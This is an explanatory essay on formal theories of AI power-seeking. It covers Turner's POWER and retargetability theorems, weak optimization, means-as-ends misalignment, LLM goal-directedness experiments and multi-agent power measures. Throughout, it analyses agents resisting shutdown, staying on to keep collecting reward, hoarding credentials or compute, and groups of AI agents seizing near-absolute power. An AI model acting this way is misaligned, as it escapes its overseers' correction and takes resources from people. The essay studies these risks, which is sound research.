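He also constructs an environment where counting gives a strange result, replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most goals favour going there. Designers could then apparently make agents safe by adding enough harmless states. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would instead see these states as much the same and value them similarly. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't determine what the agent wants, it is unclear why having only one shutdown state should.

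One can defend counting by including only states that the agent is likely to value differently. There are probably more of these in the outside world than in either shutdown or Dreamland. But this defence requires knowing what the agent's training made it care about, and counting was appealing because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad adds that even a sound argument that agents would avoid shutdown would not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Resisting shutdown helps explain why people could not stop an agent that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to. An agent could seek POWER for another purpose, such as saving whales.

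We therefore need different distributions for different questions. If we know nothing about an agent, treating all permutations of its goal equally is reasonable. If we know how a company trained it, we should ask which goals that process tends to produce. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes this point about designers. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices they will actually make, not the choices they would make without any judgment. He accepts that choosing good rewards may be difficult, but says that this claim needs a separate argument.

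Training can make an agent more or less inclined to seek power. Tarsney notes that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, but that someone who knew nothing about the agent should consider an equally strong attraction just as likely. We do know something about deployed agents, however. Training them to accept correction makes the aversion more likely, while rewarding them for finishing a task despite obstacles may have the opposite effect.

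Thorstad offers some evidence that language models understand such limits. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The reply shows that the model could give the right moral reasons, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a difficult task.

For a population, the relevant distribution is the actual mix of goals among the agents in use. Permutation counts would estimate the share of agents that favour keeping power only if developers had assigned goals blindly and independently. Neither condition is realistic, especially when many agents are copies of one model. Ten thousand copies share the goals that one training process produced, so they count as a single draw.

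### Near-absolute power for a group

An agent with absolute power could bring about any lottery it liked, so no other position could offer it more, and there is no need to rank different kinds of power. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related point that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the trade-offs an AI system faces become much more complex.

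A single agent with an account and a monthly budget is very far from meeting this condition. No theorem settles whether thousands of such agents could meet it together, so the following argument is only an inference from Tarsney's definitions.

A group could have enough ability to meet the condition even if none of its members did. If 1,000 agents each control one of a region's 1,000 equal-sized generators, together they decide whether the region has electricity, while each alone can change the supply by only 0.1%. But Tarsney's result also requires a single utility function that ranks what the group could do. Copies that share a goal and can coordinate might come close to having one. Agents with different goals do not, and absolute power for the group may be worth very little to each of them.

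Suppose 1,000 agents care about which of 100 outcomes occurs, and each agent's utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If nobody intervenes, the outcome is random and worth 0.5 to each agent on average. An agent with absolute power would choose its favourite outcome, worth about 0.99. To get that power, an agent would accept a risk of almost 50% of ending up with 0.

If the group took power and drew lots to decide who chooses the outcome, each agent could expect a utility of about 0.5005, which would justify a risk of about one in 1,000. If the agents instead chose the outcome with the highest average utility, each could expect about 0.52, which would justify a risk of about one in 23. Near-absolute power is therefore much less tempting to this group than to a single agent, even if coordination takes no effort or resources.

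This calculation assumes that everyone has to live with the same outcome, but money, computing time and electricity can be divided. If each agent cares only about its own budget, the group could satisfy all its members by taking resources from people outside it, so near-absolute power for the group could be valuable to each of them. Agents would still have to take part in the attempt to gain that power. If joining is risky and one more participant hardly changes the chance of success, an agent that expects a share either way does better to let the others take the risk.

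## Weak optimization and how much power-seeking survives it

The logit choice rule is a standard model of weak optimizers like those in the opening case. If an option *a* is worth V(a) to the agent, the agent picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(λV(a)) / Σ exp(λV(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options *b*. The parameter λ is the agent's optimization strength. With two options, only the difference Δ between their values matters, and the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)). Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, uses this formula to model how people choose between two sequences of behaviour.

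At λ = 0, the choice is random. At λ = 0.2, the agent picks a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 about 55% of the time, which matches the lean in the opening case. This rises to 73% at λ = 1 and over 99% at λ = 5. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ.

### Agents that only look weak

A short-sighted agent can look like a weak optimizer. In the earlier example of the computing budget, an optimal agent with γ = 0.5 always uses up the budget, while a weak optimizer with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2 keeps it about 52% of the time. If the reward for keeping the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the short-sighted agent switches to always keeping it, while the weak optimizer keeps it only about 56% of the time.

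An agent may also fail to seek power because it doesn't know where power lies. Turner and colleagues treat this case in an appendix on suboptimal POWER. They begin with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Ordinary POWER counts that policy anyway, because it assumes optimal choice. Suboptimal POWER instead uses pol(R, γ), the best policy that the agent knows about for the reward function R:

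POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V_R^pol(s′, γ)].

Here s′ is the next state the agent reaches from *s*, and V_R^pol is the discounted reward the known policy collects from s′. For γ = 1, the definition takes the limit as γ approaches 1.

In their example, half the actions at the start lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one resting place and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third resting place, one to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. The number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth resting place.

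The authors compare three policies at γ = 1, with an independent reward for each place from the same distribution:

- An agent that knows nothing acts at random. Its suboptimal POWER at the start is the average of one draw, which is 1/2 if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.
- An agent that has found three of the places goes to the best of them. Its suboptimal POWER is the average of the best of three draws, or 3/4.
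- An agent that knows the whole environment gets the best of five draws, or 5/6 on average.

The second agent has more suboptimal POWER on the left, where it knows two places, than on the right, where it knows one. The third agent has more on the right, where it knows three places. An agent with gaps in its knowledge can therefore seek power very consistently and still go to a different place than an optimal agent would.

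An agent with a slightly wrong goal may be a very strong optimizer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an MDP with three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal at each step. The reward at the instrumental goal is −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The designers want the agent to keep cycling through the three states.

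Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A round then takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the agent's reward function is slightly wrong and gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1, because that state leads to something good. Under this reward function, going round earns 1.05 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so an agent that optimizes it perfectly stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

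Marklund and colleagues describe such errors with a degree of conflation, β. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, the wrong reward function is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the state's value, which is the later reward the state leads to. They prove that even a very small fixed β produces an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% suffices. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and they leave a more general version to future work.

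The error can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. People often prefer behaviour that leaves an agent in a promising position. If the learning method assumes that people care only about rewards already received, it can mistake value for reward. Van Roy describes an agent trained this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top. The longer version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), applies the idea to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down and its learned reward function also rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

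Weak optimization makes the same error far less harmful. An agent that chose at random between moving and staying would take 196 steps on average to leave the common state and spend 2 steps at the instrumental goal. Its true reward would average 98/199, or about 0.49 per step. This average would barely change if the agent's probability of staying at the instrumental goal were 0.55 instead of 0.5. A population of weak optimizers could therefore seem safe with a flawed reward function that would cause serious trouble once developers trained the agents to pursue it harder.

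### What retargetability requires

Turner and Tadepalli extend the power-seeking results beyond optimal agents. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and the two fruits in Pac-Man. Let θ stand for the settings that determine the agent's choice, such as its utility function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up in A. Definition 3.3 counts *f* as simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ works for every θ:

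if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

Definition 3.5 requires *n* such permutations. Each must turn every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B. The resulting settings must be allowed, and two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting points. By the same counting argument as in Pac-Man, Theorem 3.6 then shows that settings favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least *n* to one in every orbit.

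An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random passes this test. It survives with probability 2/3 under every goal, so no goal makes death more likely than survival and none needs to be retargeted. An agent that always goes to the ghost fails, because permuting its goal doesn't change what it does. Similarly, the theorem implies nothing about an agent that, whatever its goal, gives up its account after every job.

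Incompetence can also make an agent fail the test. In Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so swapping rewards cannot make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve.

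Their appendix proves the *n*-to-one result for several kinds of agent that choose among outcomes, if B contains *n* copies of A. One is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which follows the logit rule with λ equal to 1 divided by a "temperature". If the outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 and λ = 1, Pac-Man dies with probability 99.3% when death has the highest value and 0.7% when it has the second highest. Survival is more likely than death under four of the six goals.

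Lowering λ to 0.02 makes the agent about as weak on this scale as λ = 0.2 does on a scale from 0 to 1. The three probabilities of death are then about 37%, 33% and 30%, so the agent is more likely to survive than die under all six goals. Weaker optimization has increased the number of goals for which this is true by bringing the agent closer to choosing at random among outcomes, two-thirds of which involve survival.

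Satisficing agents pick at random among the outcomes that reach a threshold. With the same values and a threshold of 3, Pac-Man always survives under two of the six goals. Under the other four, death and one fruit both reach the threshold, so he survives half the time. The theorem still holds because no goal makes death more likely than survival, but four goals make them equally likely. The paper's caption says two-thirds of goals make survival strictly more likely, which is correct for the other agents in the table but not for this one. Even an agent that minimises its own utility survives under four of the six goals. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes involve survival and how many involve death, and we can infer little from it about how strongly the agent pursues its goal.

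All these agents choose among outcomes and can reliably reach the one they choose. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that picking a random destination and driving there differs from turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man picks between left and right at random, he meets the ghost half the time, rather than the third of the time he would if he picked at random among the three outcomes.

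### A fork for a weak optimizer

A small example shows how much this difference matters. At a fork, an agent can go left to a single outcome with reward *x*, or right and then choose between two outcomes with rewards *y* and *z*. The three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes right unless *x* is the largest, so it goes right with probability 2/3. The calculations that follow apply the logit rule to this fork and do not come from the published theorems.

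When λ is small, 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)) is approximately 1/2 + λΔ/4, where Δ is now the value of going right minus the value of going left. Suppose first that the agent chooses weakly at the fork but expects to choose well later. Going right is then worth the larger of *y* and *z*, which averages 2/3, and going left is worth *x*, which averages 1/2. The average of Δ is 1/6, so the agent goes right with probability

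1/2 + (λ/4) · (1/6) = 1/2 + λ/24, approximately.

An agent that knows it will choose just as weakly later has less reason to go right. At the second choice, it picks *y* with probability 1/2 + λ(y − z)/4, approximately. Going right is therefore worth about

(y + z)/2 + λ(y − z)²/4.

The first term averages 1/2, which is also the average value of going left. The average of (y − z)² is 1/6, so the second term averages λ/24. This is now the average of Δ, and the agent goes right with probability

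1/2 + (λ/4) · (λ/24) = 1/2 + λ²/96, approximately.

The extra option adds little because the agent uses it poorly. Suboptimal POWER gives the same result if the agent's policy is a single logit choice between two resting places. At γ = 1, a state that offers this choice has suboptimal POWER of about 1/2 + λ/24, compared with 2/3 for an optimal agent.

If the noise applies to outcomes instead, the agent uses the logit rule to choose among all three outcomes at once, then goes to the one it picked. The three rewards have the same distribution, so the agent is equally likely to pick each outcome. It therefore goes right with probability 2/3, whatever λ is.

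| Optimization strength | Noise over actions, expects to choose well later | Noise over actions, expects to choose as weakly later | Noise over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| λ = 0.2 | 50.8% | 50.04% | 66.7% |
| λ = 1 | 54.0% | 51.0% | 66.7% |
| Optimal choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

An agent that makes each small decision somewhat carelessly belongs in one of the middle columns, and the last column suits one that chooses a plan almost at random and then carries it out competently. A language-model agent that writes a plan before acting could fall in between.

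With noise over actions, adding more outcomes on the right doesn't make a weakly optimizing agent much more likely to go right. If the right side offers 999 outcomes, an optimal agent goes right 99.9% of the time. But the best of those outcomes is still worth at most 1, so the average advantage of going right is just under 1/2. An agent with λ = 0.2 goes right about 52.5% of the time if it expects to choose well later, and about 50.1% if it doesn't.

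Retargetability depends only on which probability is larger, so it doesn't measure how small these leans are. An agent that expects to choose well later favours going right whenever *y* or *z* is the largest reward, which is the case in four of the six orderings. This holds for every λ above 0, so theorem 3.6 applies with *n* = 2 even if the lean is one in a million. Whether such leans add up across a population is a separate question.

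If an agent expects to choose weakly later, even the direction of the result can change. Suppose the three rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order, and λ = 0.2. If the left outcome has the reward of 0.6, going right means choosing weakly between 1 and 0, which is worth only about 0.55, so the agent leans left. It also leans left if the left outcome has the reward of 1, which makes four of the six orderings. If the middle reward is 0.4 instead, it leans right under four of the six. The agent therefore doesn't always favour the side with more options under most orderings. It favours that side only on average, by λ²/96 when rewards are uniform.

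High stakes can offset much of this weakness. If the agent collects its reward at each of 100 later steps, without discounting, each value is 100 times as large, and a λ of 0.2 has the effect of a λ of 20. The agent then goes right about 66% of the time, almost as often as an optimal agent. If the logit rule is a good model, an agent that seems almost indifferent in small tests could choose very consistently when the consequences last a long time. But this depends on the agent comparing total rewards, since an agent that compares average rewards per step would remain weak. Only experiments can show which description fits a given AI agent better.

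### How goal-directed are language models?

Researchers have begun to measure how far language models fall short of full optimization. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average score, R₀ is the score of random actions, and R* is the score the agent would get if it used its capabilities fully. A value of 0 means that the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means that it does as well as it can. A poor planner that does its best can therefore score 1.

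For a logit agent choosing between the two outcomes on the right of the fork, R is about 1/2 + λ/24, R₀ is 1/2 and R* is 2/3. Its goal-directedness is therefore about λ/4, or 0.05 at λ = 0.2. Multiplying the larger of the two leans at the fork, λ/24, by λ/4 gives the smaller one, λ²/96.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five virtual blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements with random errors of about 10%. The researchers estimated R* by testing the parts of each task separately. For example, they measured how accurately a model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its tower would be if it were equally accurate during the full task.

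Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially at gathering information. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

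The best models were therefore much stronger optimizers of their assigned task than an agent with λ = 0.2. A logit agent with a goal-directedness of 0.9 in the two-outcome choice would have a λ between 8 and 9, and would go right at the fork about 65% of the time. Companies have since released more capable models, but the blocks tasks alone cannot show whether those models use their abilities more fully.

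The results also concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given a model other aims, such as keeping its answers short, which could explain why it skips measurements. An agent might pursue its assigned job strongly and care only slightly about keeping its account, or the other way round. A single λ for the whole agent would then be misleading.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with optimal policies in small mazes. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It chose optimal steps less often in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that a maze's difficulty mattered more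 than its particular layout.

When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it got the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. This shows an attraction to the key only if the model would otherwise have taken the two paths equally often.

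The useless key resembles the instrumental goal in Marklund and colleagues' example because it is normally a means to something else. A model might similarly keep credentials or computing credit it no longer needs because such things are usually useful. This would be a habit from training rather than a calculation about future options, so theorems about optimal choice would not predict it. The maze experiment is weak evidence that a model would do this, because picking up a key takes only a few steps and affects no one else.

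Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations and found a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its wrong turns may reflect inaccuracies in the map rather than a weak goal. Measures based on behaviour alone cannot easily separate these two causes.

Behavioural measures of goal-directedness are harder to interpret when other agents are present. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that these measures work poorly with vague goals, under uncertainty and in settings with several agents. For instance, an agent that gives up its account in a crowded market may be optimizing weakly or responding correctly to the price.

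## Measuring power when several agents act

POWER averages an agent's optimal value over many reward functions. Each reward function has exactly one optimal value when a single agent acts in a fixed environment, but may have no single optimal value when several agents are optimizing, because what each agent can get depends on what the others do.

Suppose two agents each send a job to either a fast server or a slow one. An agent gets a reward of 1 if its job has the fast server to itself and 0.4 if its job has the slow server to itself. If both agents pick the same server, both jobs fail and each agent gets 0. An agent can therefore get 1 if the other always picks the slow server, but only 0.4 if the other always picks the fast one.

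This game has three Nash equilibria, so assuming that both agents play well doesn't determine what each one earns. In two of the equilibria, one agent uses the fast server and the other uses the slow one. In the third, each agent picks the fast server with probability 5/7 and earns 2/7 on average, or about 0.29. An agent that plays optimally could therefore earn 1, 0.4 or 0.29, and the definition of POWER gives no basis for choosing among these values.

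Turner at first considered measuring what an agent could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop it. This gives a definite answer, but it treats all the other agents as enemies, and most members of a large population would be indifferent to any particular agent.

### POWER in a Bayesian game

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, proposed treating the other agents' behaviour as part of an agent's situation. POWER in an MDP depends on the current state, but in his version it depends on the other players' strategies, whether or not those strategies are good.

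His setting is a Bayesian game. Each player first learns its own type, which determines its reward function and so represents its goal. All players know the probability distribution that the types come from. They then choose their actions simultaneously, and each player's reward depends on its type and everyone's actions.

Let σ be the list of all players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ the same list without player *i*. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, a, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player *i* can expect from action *a* if its type is tᵢ. This expectation allows for the player's uncertainty about the others' types and for any randomness in their actions. Then

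POWER(i, σ) = E[maxₐ fᵢ(tᵢ, a, σ₋ᵢ)],

where E averages over player *i*'s own types. As in the single-agent case, the player learns its goal and then picks the best action for it. The game has only one round, so the formula needs no discount factor.

Player *i*'s own strategy does not appear in the formula. An agent that plays badly has as much POWER as one that plays perfectly against the same opponents, because POWER measures the opportunities that the other players leave open. Those players can be arbitrarily weak, so the definition suits a population of weak optimizers. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, another of Stavrianos's posts, points out that we could not describe imperfect play if we considered only Nash equilibria.

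Turner has since added a warning to the post about POWER, saying he now thinks it is a mistake to treat training rewards as an AI system's goals, because they shape the system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goals. The types in the definition therefore have to stand for goals the agents actually have.

### Why total POWER has a minimum

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* whatever their types and actions. By Stavrianos's theorem, the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only if their strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies for every type that player could have.

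The proof is short. For any type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the strategy it actually uses, because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. If Uᵢ(σ) is the reward that player *i* actually expects, then POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ). Adding over all players gives

Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(σ) = c.

The last step holds because the rewards always add up to *c*. The two sums are equal only if no player could do better with any type that can occur, which is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

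The proof also shows that the excess over *c* is the total of what each player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. These gains may be incompatible, so total POWER can exceed the total reward available.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so *c* is 0. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Heads then earns player 1 an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2q. The better of the two earns |2q − 1|, which is player 1's POWER. By the same reasoning player 2's POWER is |2p − 1|, and the total is

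|2p − 1| + |2q − 1|.

| *p* | *q* | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 0 at the only equilibrium, where both players choose at random, and 2 when both are completely predictable. Either player could then win every round if the other didn't react, but they can't both win.

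Stavrianos concludes that total POWER tends to fall as players' strategies improve, since better play gives opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. But total POWER can rise when a player earns more against its current opponent. Between the second and third rows of the table, player 1 notices that player 2 slightly favours heads and starts choosing heads every time. This raises player 1's average reward from 0 to 0.1, but it also raises total POWER from 0.1 to 1.1 because player 1 has become predictable. In a two-player constant-sum game, a change in a player's strategy lowers the opponent's POWER only if it raises the player's own worst-case reward.

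A weak optimizer can still play well. For example, a purely random agent (λ = 0) plays matching pennies perfectly. We can therefore see the effect that Stavrianos describes in weak optimizers only in games where random choice is a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 agents can each claim part of one unit of computing credit. An administrator divides the unit equally among the agents that claim it, or among all of them if nobody does. Claiming is always the better choice. If every agent claims 55% of the time, an agent that switched to always claiming would expect 1/550 of a unit, so total POWER across the agents is 1,000/550, or about 1.82 units. The total would be 2 if the agents chose at random and 1 if they were all optimal. By this measure, total power falls as the agents become better optimizers.

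The agents cannot use the extra 0.82 units together. Each gets 1/1,000 of a unit on average, whether they all claim 55% of the time or every time. Any single agent could gain from the extra POWER by claiming more consistently before the others do. If one of the 1,000 claimants were a person, her POWER would fall from about 1/550 to 1/1,000 as the AI agents came to claim every time, even though none of them was trying to affect her.

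### Is the result obvious?

When Stavrianos published the theorem, a commenter, adamShimi, found it clean but rather obvious, because in a game where one player's gain is the others' loss, better play by one leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the claim about instrumental convergence had also seemed obvious before anyone proved it, and that the new proof used a measure that mirrors the one in the single-agent theorems. Turner had at first wrongly expected the players' POWER to add up to a constant whatever they did, and didn't believe Stavrianos's claim.

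AdamShimi then reread the proof and became somewhat more positive. On his first reading he had missed that POWER measures how well a player could do if everyone else's behaviour stayed fixed, not whether the player will win. The inequality is still elementary, and the contribution is mainly the definition, which makes it possible to state precisely that power becomes scarce.

Another commenter disliked the implication that everyone has more power when everyone is incompetent, and suggested counting only each player's share of a fixed total. We could do this by replacing the best action in the formula with the player's actual strategy, so that the total would always be *c* however well anyone played. But the measure would then just be expected reward, and would no longer reflect how much a stronger agent could gain from the weak play of others.

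The more serious limitation is that real agents rarely play constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as it would if the others did exactly what it wanted. This can't hold for every set of strategies. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both use format A, 0.5 if both use format B, and 0 otherwise. If both are using B, neither can get more than 0.5 by switching alone, even though each would earn 1 if both used A. Agents with the same goal can therefore have little POWER if they have settled on a poor convention.

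Between these extremes, total POWER and total reward can fall together. In the earlier game of the shared computing pool, total POWER is 8 if both agents keep to their allotments, because either could get 4 by requesting extra. At the equilibrium, total POWER is 4, and total reward has fallen from 6 to 4.

Stavrianos hoped to relate the scarcity of POWER to how similar the players' goals are, and to extend the definition to games with many rounds. The theorem covers neither, although later gridworld experiments with one human and one AI agent use a version of POWER for repeated moves. Adding up the agents' POWER also requires a common unit of reward. If we measured one agent's rewards in cents instead of dollars, its POWER would be 100 times as large and would dominate the total. There is no standard way to choose that unit when one agent repairs code and another answers customers.

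### Empowerment when the others are noise

Empowerment avoids this problem because it uses bits instead of rewards. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. We calculate it without specifying a goal, by finding the way of choosing actions that gives the sensors the most information about which actions the agent took.

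Other agents act as noise in this channel. In matching pennies, let the outcome be whether the coins match. If player 2 always chooses heads, player 1 controls the outcome completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If player 2 chooses heads 55% of the time, player 1 has about 0.007 bits, and at 50% it has none.

Adding these numbers can overstate or understate what the group controls. Two predictable players have 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total, but the outcome has only two possibilities and so carries at most 1 bit. Two random players have 0 bits each, although their choices together decide the outcome.

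Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, developed a version for any number of agents with continuous movements. Each agent sends a signal through its actions to its own future state, and the other agents' actions interfere with it. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment is

½ ln(1 + S/(N + J)),

where S is the strength of its signal, N is the sensor noise and J is the interference. With S = 9 and N = 1, empowerment is about 1.15 if the agent is alone. An interference of 8 reduces it to about 0.35. The agents' signals affect one another, so Shah and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing how it distributes its signal.

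The first simulation joined two pendulums with an elastic tendon, and each moved to increase its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could swing upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

The second simulation gives some evidence against a general law of scarcity. In a flock of 125 agents that align with their neighbours, average empowerment fell steadily as they all turned to face the same way. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and average empowerment stayed much higher, so the agents weren't using up a fixed supply of it. But they were competing for control of their own headings, not for electricity or money, and they pursued empowerment directly instead of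 as a means to other goals.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) measures how much one agent's action can affect another agent's next action, then adds this up over everyone who might influence the second agent. The result is a training signal that makes agents responsive to one another. This sum has the same overlap problem as the one in matching pennies, so it does not measure how much the group controls.

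Another approach compares one party's empowerment under two policies, which requires no total. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase a user's empowerment in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They measured empowerment by the information that the bystander's actual behaviour conveys, not the maximum it could convey.

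The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage, and changing its objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same. The user and bystander were simulated, and the bystander didn't adapt to the assistant. Still, the experiment shows how people can lose power to an agent that is only serving someone else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager.

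### Power over teammates

An agent can also lose power to another by depending on it. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures how much agent *j* could reduce agent *i*'s expected reward by choosing the worst possible action for one step, after which all agents return to their usual policies. If all of *j*'s actions are equally bad for *i*, *j* has no power over *i*.

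Li and Dennis tested the measure in a cooking game with two agents and two kinds of soup. The team makes the most soup, nine bowls, if one agent uses a shared pot near both agents, but the other agent can then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If each uses its own, more distant pot, they make eight. Li and Dennis trained agents to give up some reward in exchange for less exposure to each other's power. With their more reliable method, that exposure fell by about 60%, while the team's score fell by about 10%, from 105 to 94.

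With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that the others have over each agent, and they leave the best way of combining it to future work. Adding up each agent's power can overstate or understate what the agents can do together. Suppose a workflow is worth 10 to its user. If three agents work in series and any of them can stop it, each has power of 10 over the user and the sum is 30, but the user can lose only 10. If the three agents back one another up, none can stop the workflow alone, so each has power of 0 and the sum is 0, even if all three are copies of one model and would fail together. For a large population of similar agents, understating their combined power is the more worrying error, because checking agents one at a time would miss it. Voting-power indices, which count how often a member of a group is decisive, are one response to this kind of problem.

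### A measure of human power

None of these measures was designed to track how much power a whole human population has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one for AI systems to increase, gently, instead of pursuing ordinary rewards. They begin with C(g), the probability that a person would attain a goal *g* if she pursued it, discounted for delay. It depends on a model of how people actually behave, mistakes included, and averages other people's behaviour over the goals they might have. A person's individual power, in bits, is

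I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of attaining her choice has log₂ *k* bits. A larger ζ gives more weight to goals that she can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

Under this measure, having more options can reduce a person's power. Suppose she follows the logit rule with strength λ, and her goal is worth 1 and everything else 0. Heitzig and Potham show that the number of options giving her the most power is about (e^λ − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, this is about 19 for λ = 3. For λ = 0.2 it is below 1, so she has the most power with a single option, because a second would make her too likely to choose the wrong one. Adding an option could not lower her POWER, which assumes that she chooses perfectly. This difference depends on the preference for reliability, since the best number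 of options grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all the people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly P protects those with the least power. This is deliberately not a plain sum. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P is negative however much power the other gains. With three people, raising two of them from 1 bit to 3 bits would outweigh the third person's loss of her only bit. A larger ξ requires more winners to offset each such loss: with ξ = 3, even seven could not do it.

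These are value judgments about whose power matters most, and Heitzig and Potham present them as such. They show that a person's power adds up across independent parts of her life, but that their other requirements rule this out for the combined power of several people. Summing individual power would let gains by the powerful compensate for others losing everything, which Heitzig and Potham want to prevent.

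Empowerment is a poor substitute for this measure because it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that high individual power guarantees some empowerment, but not the reverse. If someone rewired a control panel so that every button produced the wrong result, its user would keep her empowerment but attain none of her goals, at least until she learned the new wiring. In the paper's simulations of random one-step environments, the different measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

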